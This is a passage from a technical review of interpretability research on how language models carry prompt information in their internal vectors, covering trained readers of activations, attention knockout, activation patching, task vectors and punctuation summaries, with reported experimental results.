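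They also acknowledge that the verbaliser's descriptions could include inferences that go beyond the vector, and that statements in them can't be traced to particular parts of the vector. Each vector takes around 500 tokens to describe, so covering every position of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right vector. In their hypothetical example, a description includes the claims that a vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

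They also interpret the deletion experiment differently. If reconstruction measured truth, a false claim should count against a description whether or not it was close to the topic. Related falsehoods help more than unrelated ones, which suggests to them that the score rewards closeness to the topic. They accept that editing the descriptions changed the model's behaviour, but point out that the evidence came from that change, not from the reconstruction score.

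Their argument is convincing for statements about what a model intends or believes, which nobody can check against the prompt. It matters less for statements about the prompt itself, which anyone with the text can verify. The descriptions are therefore reasonable evidence that a single vector from the later middle layers retains the theme of a long text, but poor evidence for any particular detail. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 also doesn't mean that 60 to 80 per cent of the vector's content is understood.

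### Asking a vector questions

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about vectors instead of describing them freely. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model that takes one or more vectors and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?". Its roughly one million training examples included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that required predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the positions the vectors came from.

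One of their tests largely rules out guessing from the text. It used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The prompts did not contain the word, and the oracle was a copy of the original Gemma, which had never learned the secrets, so it had to rely on the vectors. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. These figures used vectors from every position in the prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues report that a single position can work better in this test.

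The secret words came from the models' training, so a vector can carry information that isn't in the prompt. In another test, the secret was an instruction written in the prompt in base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. The target model decoded and followed the instruction without mentioning it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind.

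A question can also prompt an invented answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 per cent. The oracles also produced confident but invented explanations. The researchers consider these errors harder to spot than the verbaliser's, because the question supplies material for a plausible story.

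Oracles can also miss information that is in the vectors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. Training an oracle on the vectors of a model that hid a word, such as "leaf", made it worse at finding that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

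A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the information had reached them. They may have learned to ignore the word because every vector they trained on contained it.

### Concepts a model is ready to name

Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), uses a reader that can't make up a story. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the vector at one position affects the last layer's vectors at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives a single matrix J per layer. They call the resulting method the Jacobian lens:

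scores for each word = softmax(unembedding × J × vector)

The lens rescales the vector before the unembedding, as the model does in its own last step. It then ranks the words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. J is the same for every prompt, so the lens can't add details that would fit the context. Its main weakness is that it finds only concepts that a single token can express.

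The lens usually finds no more than about 25 concepts strongly active at one position. Together they account for at most 10 per cent of the vector's variance, but they strongly influence what the model can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a part built from the lens's directions, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. The share of variance a reader explains is therefore a poor guide to how much useful content it captures.

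The lens also revealed planned rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. However, they made this replacement at every position, so it doesn't show that one position was enough to change the rhyme, as the edit at the line break in the carrot poem did.

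The lens gives different results at different layers. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in the middle layers, but in the last few layers it showed the remaining letters of the word. Future Lens and ParaScopes also recovered the most information about later text from layers before the final ones. The last layers still keep some other information, since Sarfati and colleagues could identify novels from the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B.

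How easily a property can be read from the vector also depends on the task. The researchers showed the model the same passage after two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the other asked what part of speech the next word would be. The model answered both correctly, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only after the second question.

A property can affect the output without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke lines in about the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers at any position. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Swapping the lens's directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

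## Blocking and transplanting information at the last position

A probe or a trained reader can find information in a vector that the model never uses. To learn what information from the prompt is used at the last position, researchers interfere with the computation and check whether the answer changes. They can block the last position from attending to certain tokens, or copy a vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

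Researchers block a token with attention knockout, which sets the match between the query and that token's key to minus infinity. Softmax converts this into a weight of zero. In the prompt "refund order please", the weights at "please" were 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25. Blocking "refund" raises the other two weights to 0.64 and 0.36 and changes the output of the step from (0.502, 0.436) to (0.683, 0.272).

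The transplanting method is activation patching. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researchers save its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they damage part of the prompt, for instance by replacing some embeddings with noise, so that the model gives a different answer.
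3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but insert one saved vector from the clean run.

They then compute

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

where the score is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. Suppose the original answer leads by 8 points in the clean run and trails by 4 in the corrupted run. If it leads by 5 after patching, the recovery is 9/12, or 75 per cent.

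If a knockout changes the answer, the model needed the blocked route. A knockout that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the information may have taken another route. When a patch restores the answer, the inserted vector carried enough information to restore it.

### How a fact reaches the last position

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject, "Beats Music", or the rest of the prompt, in a few neighbouring layers at a time.

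Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. The last position therefore first collects information about what is being asked for, and later collects information from the subject.

By that point, the subject's last position contains much more than a name. When Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens at the subject's last position were related to the subject, a much larger share than at the end of the prompt. In about 70 per cent of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the requested attribute from the vector at the subject's last position. So the prompt's last position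 can receive "Apple" while most of the information the model has retrieved about Beats Music stays at the company's name.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the test on 672 facts with GPT-2 and several Mamba models. Mamba has no attention layers, but researchers can write its layers' output as a weighted sum over earlier tokens and set chosen weights to zero. In every model, blocking the subject in layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. The rest of the prompt mattered in very early layers in GPT-2 but only in later ones in Mamba. Llama 3 and Mistral behaved like GPT-2.

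Models also seem to differ in how they build up the subject's vector. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, early feed-forward layers contribute the most. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token.

Information can also reach the last position through the tokens in between. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) examined safety verdicts in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. It used pairs of inputs that differed by one word and measured how much of the difference in verdict remained after attention between certain positions was blocked. Blocking the final token's attention to the changed word in every layer left at least 92 per cent of the difference. Blocking attention to the word from the text after it left only 55 to 70 per cent,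 and blocking the final token's attention to that later text left 18 to 51 per cent. The later text had already taken in the word's effect, so the final token didn't need to attend to the word directly.

### Sums that need only two layers of access

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between positions that still lets a model do mental arithmetic. The model had to answer sums such as "42 + 20 − 15" immediately, with a single token. The numbers in the sums ranged from 0 to 100 and the answers from 0 to 999, and the chosen models have one token for each of these numbers.

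They restricted Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, in three stages:

1. During a waiting period in the first layers, no position receives information about the other numbers in this particular sum.
2. In the remaining layers, the last position can read all the others, but each of the others can read only itself and the start token.
3. The last position then also loses access to the others, except in a few layers directly after the waiting period.

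For the waiting period, Mamidanna and colleagues replaced each position's vector with an average. For the "20" in the example, they averaged the vectors at that position over many prompts of the form "x + 20 − y". The average still reflects that 20 is the middle number of a three-number calculation, but it contains nothing about 42 or 15. When the researchers tried simpler methods, either cutting attention between positions or inserting the original embeddings, the model got none of the sums right. The early layers therefore seem to need some context to identify the type of problem, even if they don't need the specific numbers.

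For sums of the form A + B + C, the model could wait for 15 layers with little drop in performance, but its performance collapsed at 16. After the wait, the last position needed access to the other positions in only two layers, the sixteenth and seventeenth. The researchers also applied the same restrictions to other calculations and to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the full model's accuracy and the percentage of its correctly answered prompts that the restricted model also got right.

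| Calculation | Llama-3-8B, full model | Llama-3-8B, restricted | Llama-3.1-8B, full model | Llama-3.1-8B, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| A + B − C | 93.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| A − B − C | 74.8 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| A + B | 96.2 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 77.1 |
| A − B | 89.9 | 98.7 | 51.8 | 88.9 |
| A × B | 93.7 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 50.3 |
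| A ÷ B | 96.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 77.9 |

The main exception among the three-number sums is A − B + C in Llama-3-8B, but the full model also usually gets these wrong. Among the other tasks, performance drops most on multiplication.

Both layers matter in the unrestricted model too. When the researchers blocked the last position's access in the sixteenth layer alone, performance on every calculation dropped sharply. Blocking only the seventeenth layer hurt performance on all but two calculations. Together the two layers have 64 attention heads, but for A + B + C the restricted model kept 95.5 per cent accuracy with only five of them. Three of these heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

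The correct answer first ranked among the model's top three tokens at the last position around layer 24, so the model apparently calculates for several layers after collecting the numbers. It also doesn't have to work out A + B at an earlier position and then add C. In "42 + 20 − 15", the restricted model can't compute 62 at the position of "20", because that position never receives the 42.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found almost the same boundary in three-digit addition with a different method, removing all attention output from a chosen layer upwards. Accuracy was essentially unchanged when the removal began at layer 17 or later, but collapsed when it began at layer 16 or earlier.

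The restrictions also work for some sums in words, but not for others:

| Form of the prompt | Addition, restricted model (%) | Subtraction, restricted model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100 | 100 |
| "What is the sum of A and B?" | 100 | 100 |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.5 | 90.5 |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Short Python program | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The full model solved at least 99 per cent of the prompts in every row. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that understanding word problems and code requires additional parts of the model. The model has to combine several words to determine that "He gave Jane 15 cookies" calls for subtraction, and it may do much of this before any information moves from those words to the last position.

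Older models also lost more accuracy under the restrictions. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J did best with a waiting period of nine layers followed by seven or eight layers of access, but even then they kept only 44 to 79 per cent of their correct answers, depending on the calculation.

These results show that late transfer is enough for many sums. The unrestricted model may still transfer numbers earlier, since it can do so from the first layer. The results also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so the positions holding a single number's digits may have to exchange information before the last position can use the number.

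### How little the upper layers need earlier positions

If the last position already holds the information needed for the prediction by the middle layers, damage to the other positions in later layers should do little harm. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this on four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters.

One experiment replaced the vector for "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector for "France" from another prompt. When the swap was made in the lower layers, the models answered "Paris". When it was made in the top third of the layers, they still answered "Rome", evidently because the last position had already received the necessary information from "Italy".

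They also manipulated all earlier positions at once. In the freezing test, they kept the vectors these positions had at a chosen layer and used them in all higher layers. In the noise tests, they replaced the vectors at a chosen layer with random ones of the same length, or shuffled their entries. Freezing only tests whether earlier positions need further processing, while noise tests whether the last position still depends on them at all. The table shows the layer, out of 32, from which each manipulation no longer lowered performance.

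| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | about 15 | about 20 to 25 |
| Sums of single digits | Llemma-7B | 16 | about 29 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Llama2-7B | about 20 | 25 to 27 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Yi-6B | 25 | never fully |
| Questions about a paragraph | Mistral-7B | 30 | never fully |
| News summaries | Llama2-7B | about 20 | never fully |

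The capitals results support the idea that the model collects information in an early phase and processes it in a later one. The boundary is much less clear for the other tasks. Mistral needed up-to-date vectors from the paragraph until almost the last layer. Noise is a harsh test, though, because the last position still attends to the random vectors and adds them to its own. A model could therefore fail even if it no longer needed anything from the earlier positions.

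Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore tried removing attention from the upper layers entirely. The effects on capitals, paragraph questions and summaries were similar to those of noise. But on sums, Llemma fell to chance no matter which layer they started from. This conflicts with the results for Llama 3, which could add three-digit numbers without attention from layer 17 on. Llemma is a different model with different training, so the boundary for arithmetic can't be a general property of Transformers.

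Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, removed even more. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice social science exam questions up to a chosen layer, zeroed the vectors at all positions except one, and let the model continue. They also did the reverse, zeroing only one position. In the later layers, the last position mattered more than any other. The same was true for science and humanities questions, and in Llama-3.2-3B. This fits the two-phase account, although the answer to each question is only one of four letters.

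Some transfers happen much earlier. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* patched individual parts of Llama2-7B as it read two-token words. Patching the attention output of layer 1 at the second token closed 53 per cent of the gap between two different words, the largest effect of any single component. The same patch had about an eighth of that effect for ordinary pairs of words. Kulumba and colleagues also found an early transfer in a model trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The signal reached the phrase's last token in layers 3 to 7 of 32. In both cases, the model had to combine neighbouring tokens into a unit before it could use them.

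### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Knockout shows when the last position needs access to other tokens, but not what it has received from them. Transplanting can show this, because the inserted vector has to work without the text it came from. Researchers have mostly done this with in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" answers "Yellow".

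In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether the last arrow's vector contains the task itself, separately from the answer:

1. They gave the model the examples and an irrelevant final item, such as "Plum".
2. They saved the vector at the last arrow after a chosen middle layer.
3. They gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one.

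Since the first run never contained "Corn", the saved vector couldn't simply hold the answer "Yellow". In the second run, the model had no access to the examples, so its only information about the task came from the vector.

They tried this on 18 tasks, including translation, grammar, capitals and simple operations on letters, with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models kept 80 to 90 per cent of their accuracy with the examples in the prompt. With neither the vector nor the examples, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. When the researchers applied the unembedding to these vectors, the top tokens sometimes included words describing the task. For translation from French, one of them was "English", although the word did not occur in the prompt.

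Such a vector might still have no effect when the prompt also contains examples. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. The first accuracy in the table is for the task in the examples, without an inserted vector, and the second is for the inserted vector's task.

| Task in the examples | Inserted task | Accuracy on the task in the examples | Accuracy on the inserted task |
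|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | Capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly followed the vector, even though all the later layers could still attend to the examples. By the middle layers, the last position seems to have stopped relying on the examples for these tasks.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced how information about the task reaches the last position. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Then they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on intact examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest effects and added up their average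 outputs to get the function vector. At the end of a prompt, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

The researchers added this vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy across six tasks, counting only items the model could answer correctly after ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
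|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x 55 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent without it. Adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that it starts a procedure that the remaining layers have to carry out.

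Todd and colleagues also tried a simpler vector, the average of the whole residual stream at the last position. On prompts without examples, adding it raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent. Hendel and colleagues reported high scores, but they overwrote the existing vector, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs to it, so the existing information could interfere with the new. Such tests can therefore underestimate what a vector contains if researchers insert it in an unsuitable way.

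A task vector comes from an ordinary forward pass, unlike the vectors that researchers optimised to make a model recite whole texts, and it carries far less information. Choosing one of 18 tasks takes just over 4 bits, and the vector doesn't need to encode how to translate or form a past tense because the model has already learned that.

### Tasks that one vector does not carry

Later work found tasks that models can learn from examples but can't perform from a single vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, combined tasks with their reverse. In one of these, the model has to turn lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower-case letters. These are accuracies for Llama-7B, with ten examples in the prompt or with a task vector instead:

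| Task | With examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|
| a → A | 100% | 91% |
| A → a | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions | 100% | 55% |
| Singular → plural | 88% | 78% |
| Plural → singular | 94% | 89% |
| Both directions | 76% | 51% |
| English → Spanish | 92% | 88% |
| Spanish → English | 89% | 75% |
| Both directions | 64% | 43% |

In the letter task, the vector led the model to the right letter but left it guessing about the case. Dong and colleagues explain this with the conjecture that a task vector works like a single example, made by mixing all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified Transformer, one example with input u and answer v produces the rule

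output = v × (u · input)

where u · input is a single number. Every output is therefore a multiple of v. If the rule turns x into y and y back into x, both have to be multiples of v, so y = c × x for some number c. Applying the rule twice multiplies x by c², and since this has to give x again, c must be 1 or −1. The rule can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap any other pair.

Two exceptions in Llama-7B fit this argument. The vector worked well for copying letters (98 per cent) and fairly well for antonyms (73 per cent, compared with 83 per cent with examples), and taking an antonym is roughly a change of sign. However, the proof applies only to the simplified model. A real model has many non-linear layers after the point of insertion, and the proof doesn't rule out a vector that makes those layers swap the case of a letter. The experiments show only that the vectors the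 researchers extracted didn't do this.

Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B prompts with four examples and found that replacing the vectors at every arrow, instead of only the last one, raised accuracy on two-way tasks only slightly, from 70.4 to 72.5 per cent.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied when task vectors form in Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion. Each example in their prompts had a labelled question and answer, and the last token was the colon just before the next answer. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, the vector at this colon worked better when more examples came before it, so it combines information from all of them.

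The two exceptions required the model to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved a lot with more examples, but even with 32, the vector recovered less than half of Gemma's accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting may require the model to track intermediate results, which it doesn't condense into one vector. Alternatively, they suggest that the vector may contain what is needed, but that inserting it doesn't restart the process.

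They also took vectors from other tokens that recur in every example, such as line breaks and the labels. A linear probe could identify the task from these vectors almost perfectly, but inserting them into a prompt without examples had hardly any effect on most tasks. A vector that could make the model perform the task usually formed only immediately before the answer.

Some prompts required several answers in a row. If the task was the same each time, such as giving the antonyms of three words, one vector could be enough for all of them. If each word needed a different task, the vector covered only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers, but inserting those alone didn't fully restore the model's performance. Li and colleagues think the information is spread over the colon and the commas. They inserted one vector at one layer at a time, so they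 can't say how well combining several layers would work.

A model may also draw on the examples more than once during a single two-step task. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) blocked models' access to the examples from a chosen layer upwards while they performed such tasks. As the block was moved to higher layers, the models tended to give the result of the first step, and then, with the block higher still, the final answer. They had evidently picked up the two steps at different layers.

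### Transplanting the end of a document

A task vector condenses examples that all illustrate the same task, whereas a document contains many separate facts, any of which a later question could concern. Shi and colleagues compared ways for one copy of a model to pass information from a document to another copy whose prompt contains only the question. An earlier method, AC, inserts the document's last vector at the last position of the question. Their own method passes on the keys and values of all the document's tokens, from selected layers.

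They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and two artificial tests, Countries and Tipsheets. The question in Countries is where someone is, given a landmark. In Tipsheets, it is which of several companies to invest in, given brief notes on each.

| What the second copy receives besides the question | HotpotQA | Countries | Tipsheets |
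|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| The document's last vector | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Keys and values from 70% of layers | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| The document's text | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

The vector was almost useless, even for Countries, where the "document" can be a single sentence such as "Uma is at the Mahaffie House". Its score on Tipsheets was about what choosing randomly among three companies would score. Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results to overwriting the second copy's own last vector, which damages its information about the question. But averaging or adding the two vectors instead hardly helped. The HotpotQA score rose to 0.19 with averaging and 0.20 with adding, about what the second copy scored with the question alone. Countries stayed at 0.00, and Tipsheets fell to 0.12 with averaging and 0.09 with adding.

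The first copy had also processed the document before anyone asked a question. Its last vector was therefore suited to predicting how the document would continue, which may not require the name of a country. The vector may still hold the landmark in some form, since earlier experiments used trained readers to recover much of the wording of very short texts. But an ordinary model couldn't use the landmark from that vector, although it could use the keys and values almost as well as the text.

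### Longer prompts, longer answers and larger models

The interventions suggest that the last position collects mainly the information needed to predict the next token, often around the middle layers. It receives the requested attribute for a factual question, the numbers for a sum, and the task after a series of examples. The evidence is strongest for short prompts, one-token answers and fairly small models.

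Most of the prompts were a single sentence, a sum or a list of word pairs. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used paragraphs and news articles, which were longer, and some models processing these texts depended on earlier positions until almost the last layer. Length may not be the reason, since these tasks also required exact wording and answers of several tokens. Longer prompts also give a model more opportunity to pass information through intermediate positions, as in the safety verdicts. The last position might then receive a result already computed at other positions, and knocking out the original words would not reveal this.

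Selective transfer looks especially complete with one-token answers because the last position needs only one fact or task. Li and colleagues' mixed tasks suggest that with longer answers, the model does part of the work after it starts answering. This is still selective transfer, but we can't use a vector taken before the first word of an answer to identify everything the model will use from the prompt.

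Model size seems less of a problem within the range researchers have tested. Function vectors worked better in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters than in GPT-J with 6 billion, and Llama-3-8B needed fewer layers of access for arithmetic than the similarly sized Pythia and GPT-J. But these models also differ in their training, and none of the experiments covers the largest commercial models. Many of the experiments include only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about what the last position receives when a model answers incorrectly.

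Most of these tests measure whether the right answer still ranks first, or how far its probability falls. They would barely detect small changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which gave Morris and colleagues' reader much of its information about the prompt's wording. The final-position vector can therefore hold information about a word even if blocking that word has no visible effect on the answer.

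## What later tokens read once the answer has begun

While writing an answer, the model keeps reading the cached keys and values of all earlier positions. Many of those positions hold information from the text before them as well as about their own token.

### Summaries at commas and full stops

In an early demonstration, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. A story ends with text like "One day, they were invited to a grand gala. John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". The word "hates" reveals John's attitude, but several attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties".

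The researchers tested whether the comma held useful information by replacing value vectors with those from a story with the opposite attitudes. They kept the attention weights fixed because the model could otherwise have attended less to the altered positions. The table shows how much the right answer's lead over the wrong one changed.

| What the researchers replaced | Change in the lead |
|---|---|
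| The phrases and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases without their commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words they followed. Tigges and colleagues then added irrelevant text, such as a sentence about John's red hat, after each statement about parties. With no added text, replacing the full stop after a statement had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the statement. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens and 1.15 with 22, so the model relied more on the summary at the full stop as the original words moved further away.

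They also ran the test on real film reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. When they replaced every comma's vector with the average comma vector, accuracy fell from 100 to 81 per cent.

These results cover a single property in small models. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) looked for context of any kind by training a model to reconstruct the preceding text from one position's vectors, combined across all layers. Across several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from the vectors at punctuation and words like "the", and worst from those at nouns.

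Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted such tokens from the input to test whether the model uses this context. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on BABILong, which scatters facts through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose.

| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
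| Common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Function words and punctuation | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| Only what GPT-4o considered safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

Deletion removes places to store a summary, but it also removes the meaning carried by words like "in" and "on". Text without punctuation is also unlike most of what the model saw in training. Having GPT-4o choose the deletions preserves more of the meaning, but the text is still unusual for the model. We therefore can't infer from the losses how much context the deleted positions would have held.

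Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, altered the vectors instead of the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two larger models, one DeepSeek and one Gemma, on puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?". In one test, they took the vector at the first full stop of a puzzle that began "Ben is purple", inserted it at the first full stop of another puzzle, and asked "Is Ben purple?". DeepSeek's answer matched the inserted fact about 60 per cent of the time when the swap was made at layer 4, compared with about 20 per cent at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had almost no effect in Gemma.

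Another test replaced vectors with zeros. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model failed without the vectors at the full stops and question mark, and succeeded with only those vectors. The same was true in one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark's vector alone was enough. But in a puzzle like Harry's, the question mark is also the prompt's last token, so by those layers its vector may just have collected what the model needs for the answer. This makes even the GPT-2 result weaker evidence for summaries.

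So models differ in how much they rely on punctuation, and newer ones may rely on it less. Chat models also receive template tokens, fixed markers that separate the system message, the user's turns and the answers. These tokens have little content of their own and recur in every conversation, so they could plausibly hold summaries, but none of these three studies tested them. There is reason for caution, because when Li, Campbell and colleagues transplanted vectors from recurring labels and line breaks, it had hardly any effect on most tasks.

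### Preparation or by-product

A comma's summary of John's attitude helps the model make a prediction many words later. Why the model would compute it at the comma is less obvious, since training scores each position only on its own next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at a position because it will be useful at later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful at later tokens too.

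Training could produce pre-caching because errors at later positions lead to corrections that pass back through attention to the computations at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked these corrections, a method they call myopic training. In a myopic model, later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but training doesn't adjust the earlier computations to make them more useful later. The difference in performance between an ordinary and a myopic model measures how much pre-caching matters.

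They first built a task that strongly favours preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to output x. If the switch is on, it has to output

sin(10 × x₁) + sin(10 × x₂) + … + sin(10 × x₁₀)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten previous numbers. The easy method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up later, though the sine is useless for the output at its own position.

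When the switch was on 1 per cent of the time, an ordinary two-layer Transformer had an error score of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic one and 1.26 for always answering zero. Any given sine had a 90 per cent chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰), but the ordinary model computed it anyway.

Language gave a different result. The researchers trained models with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens:

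| Model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No attention to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens improved the ordinary model's score by 2.05. The myopic model, whose training did not reward preparing for later tokens, achieved 1.93 of that improvement, or 94 per cent. In a further test, a model that could attend to the ordinary model's earlier vectors but only had to predict the next token scored 3.26. Helping later predictions therefore seems to make the ordinary model's current prediction only very slightly worse.

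These figures support breadcrumbs, at least for small models and short passages. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. Those models had ordinary training before myopic training began, so the gap may partly reflect that earlier training. The experiment is weak evidence about today's far larger models, and the rhymes that Claude models select at a line break look more like preparation.

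Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A Transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns a computation because it helps predict the next token at some positions, it will often perform the same computation at positions where it doesn't help.

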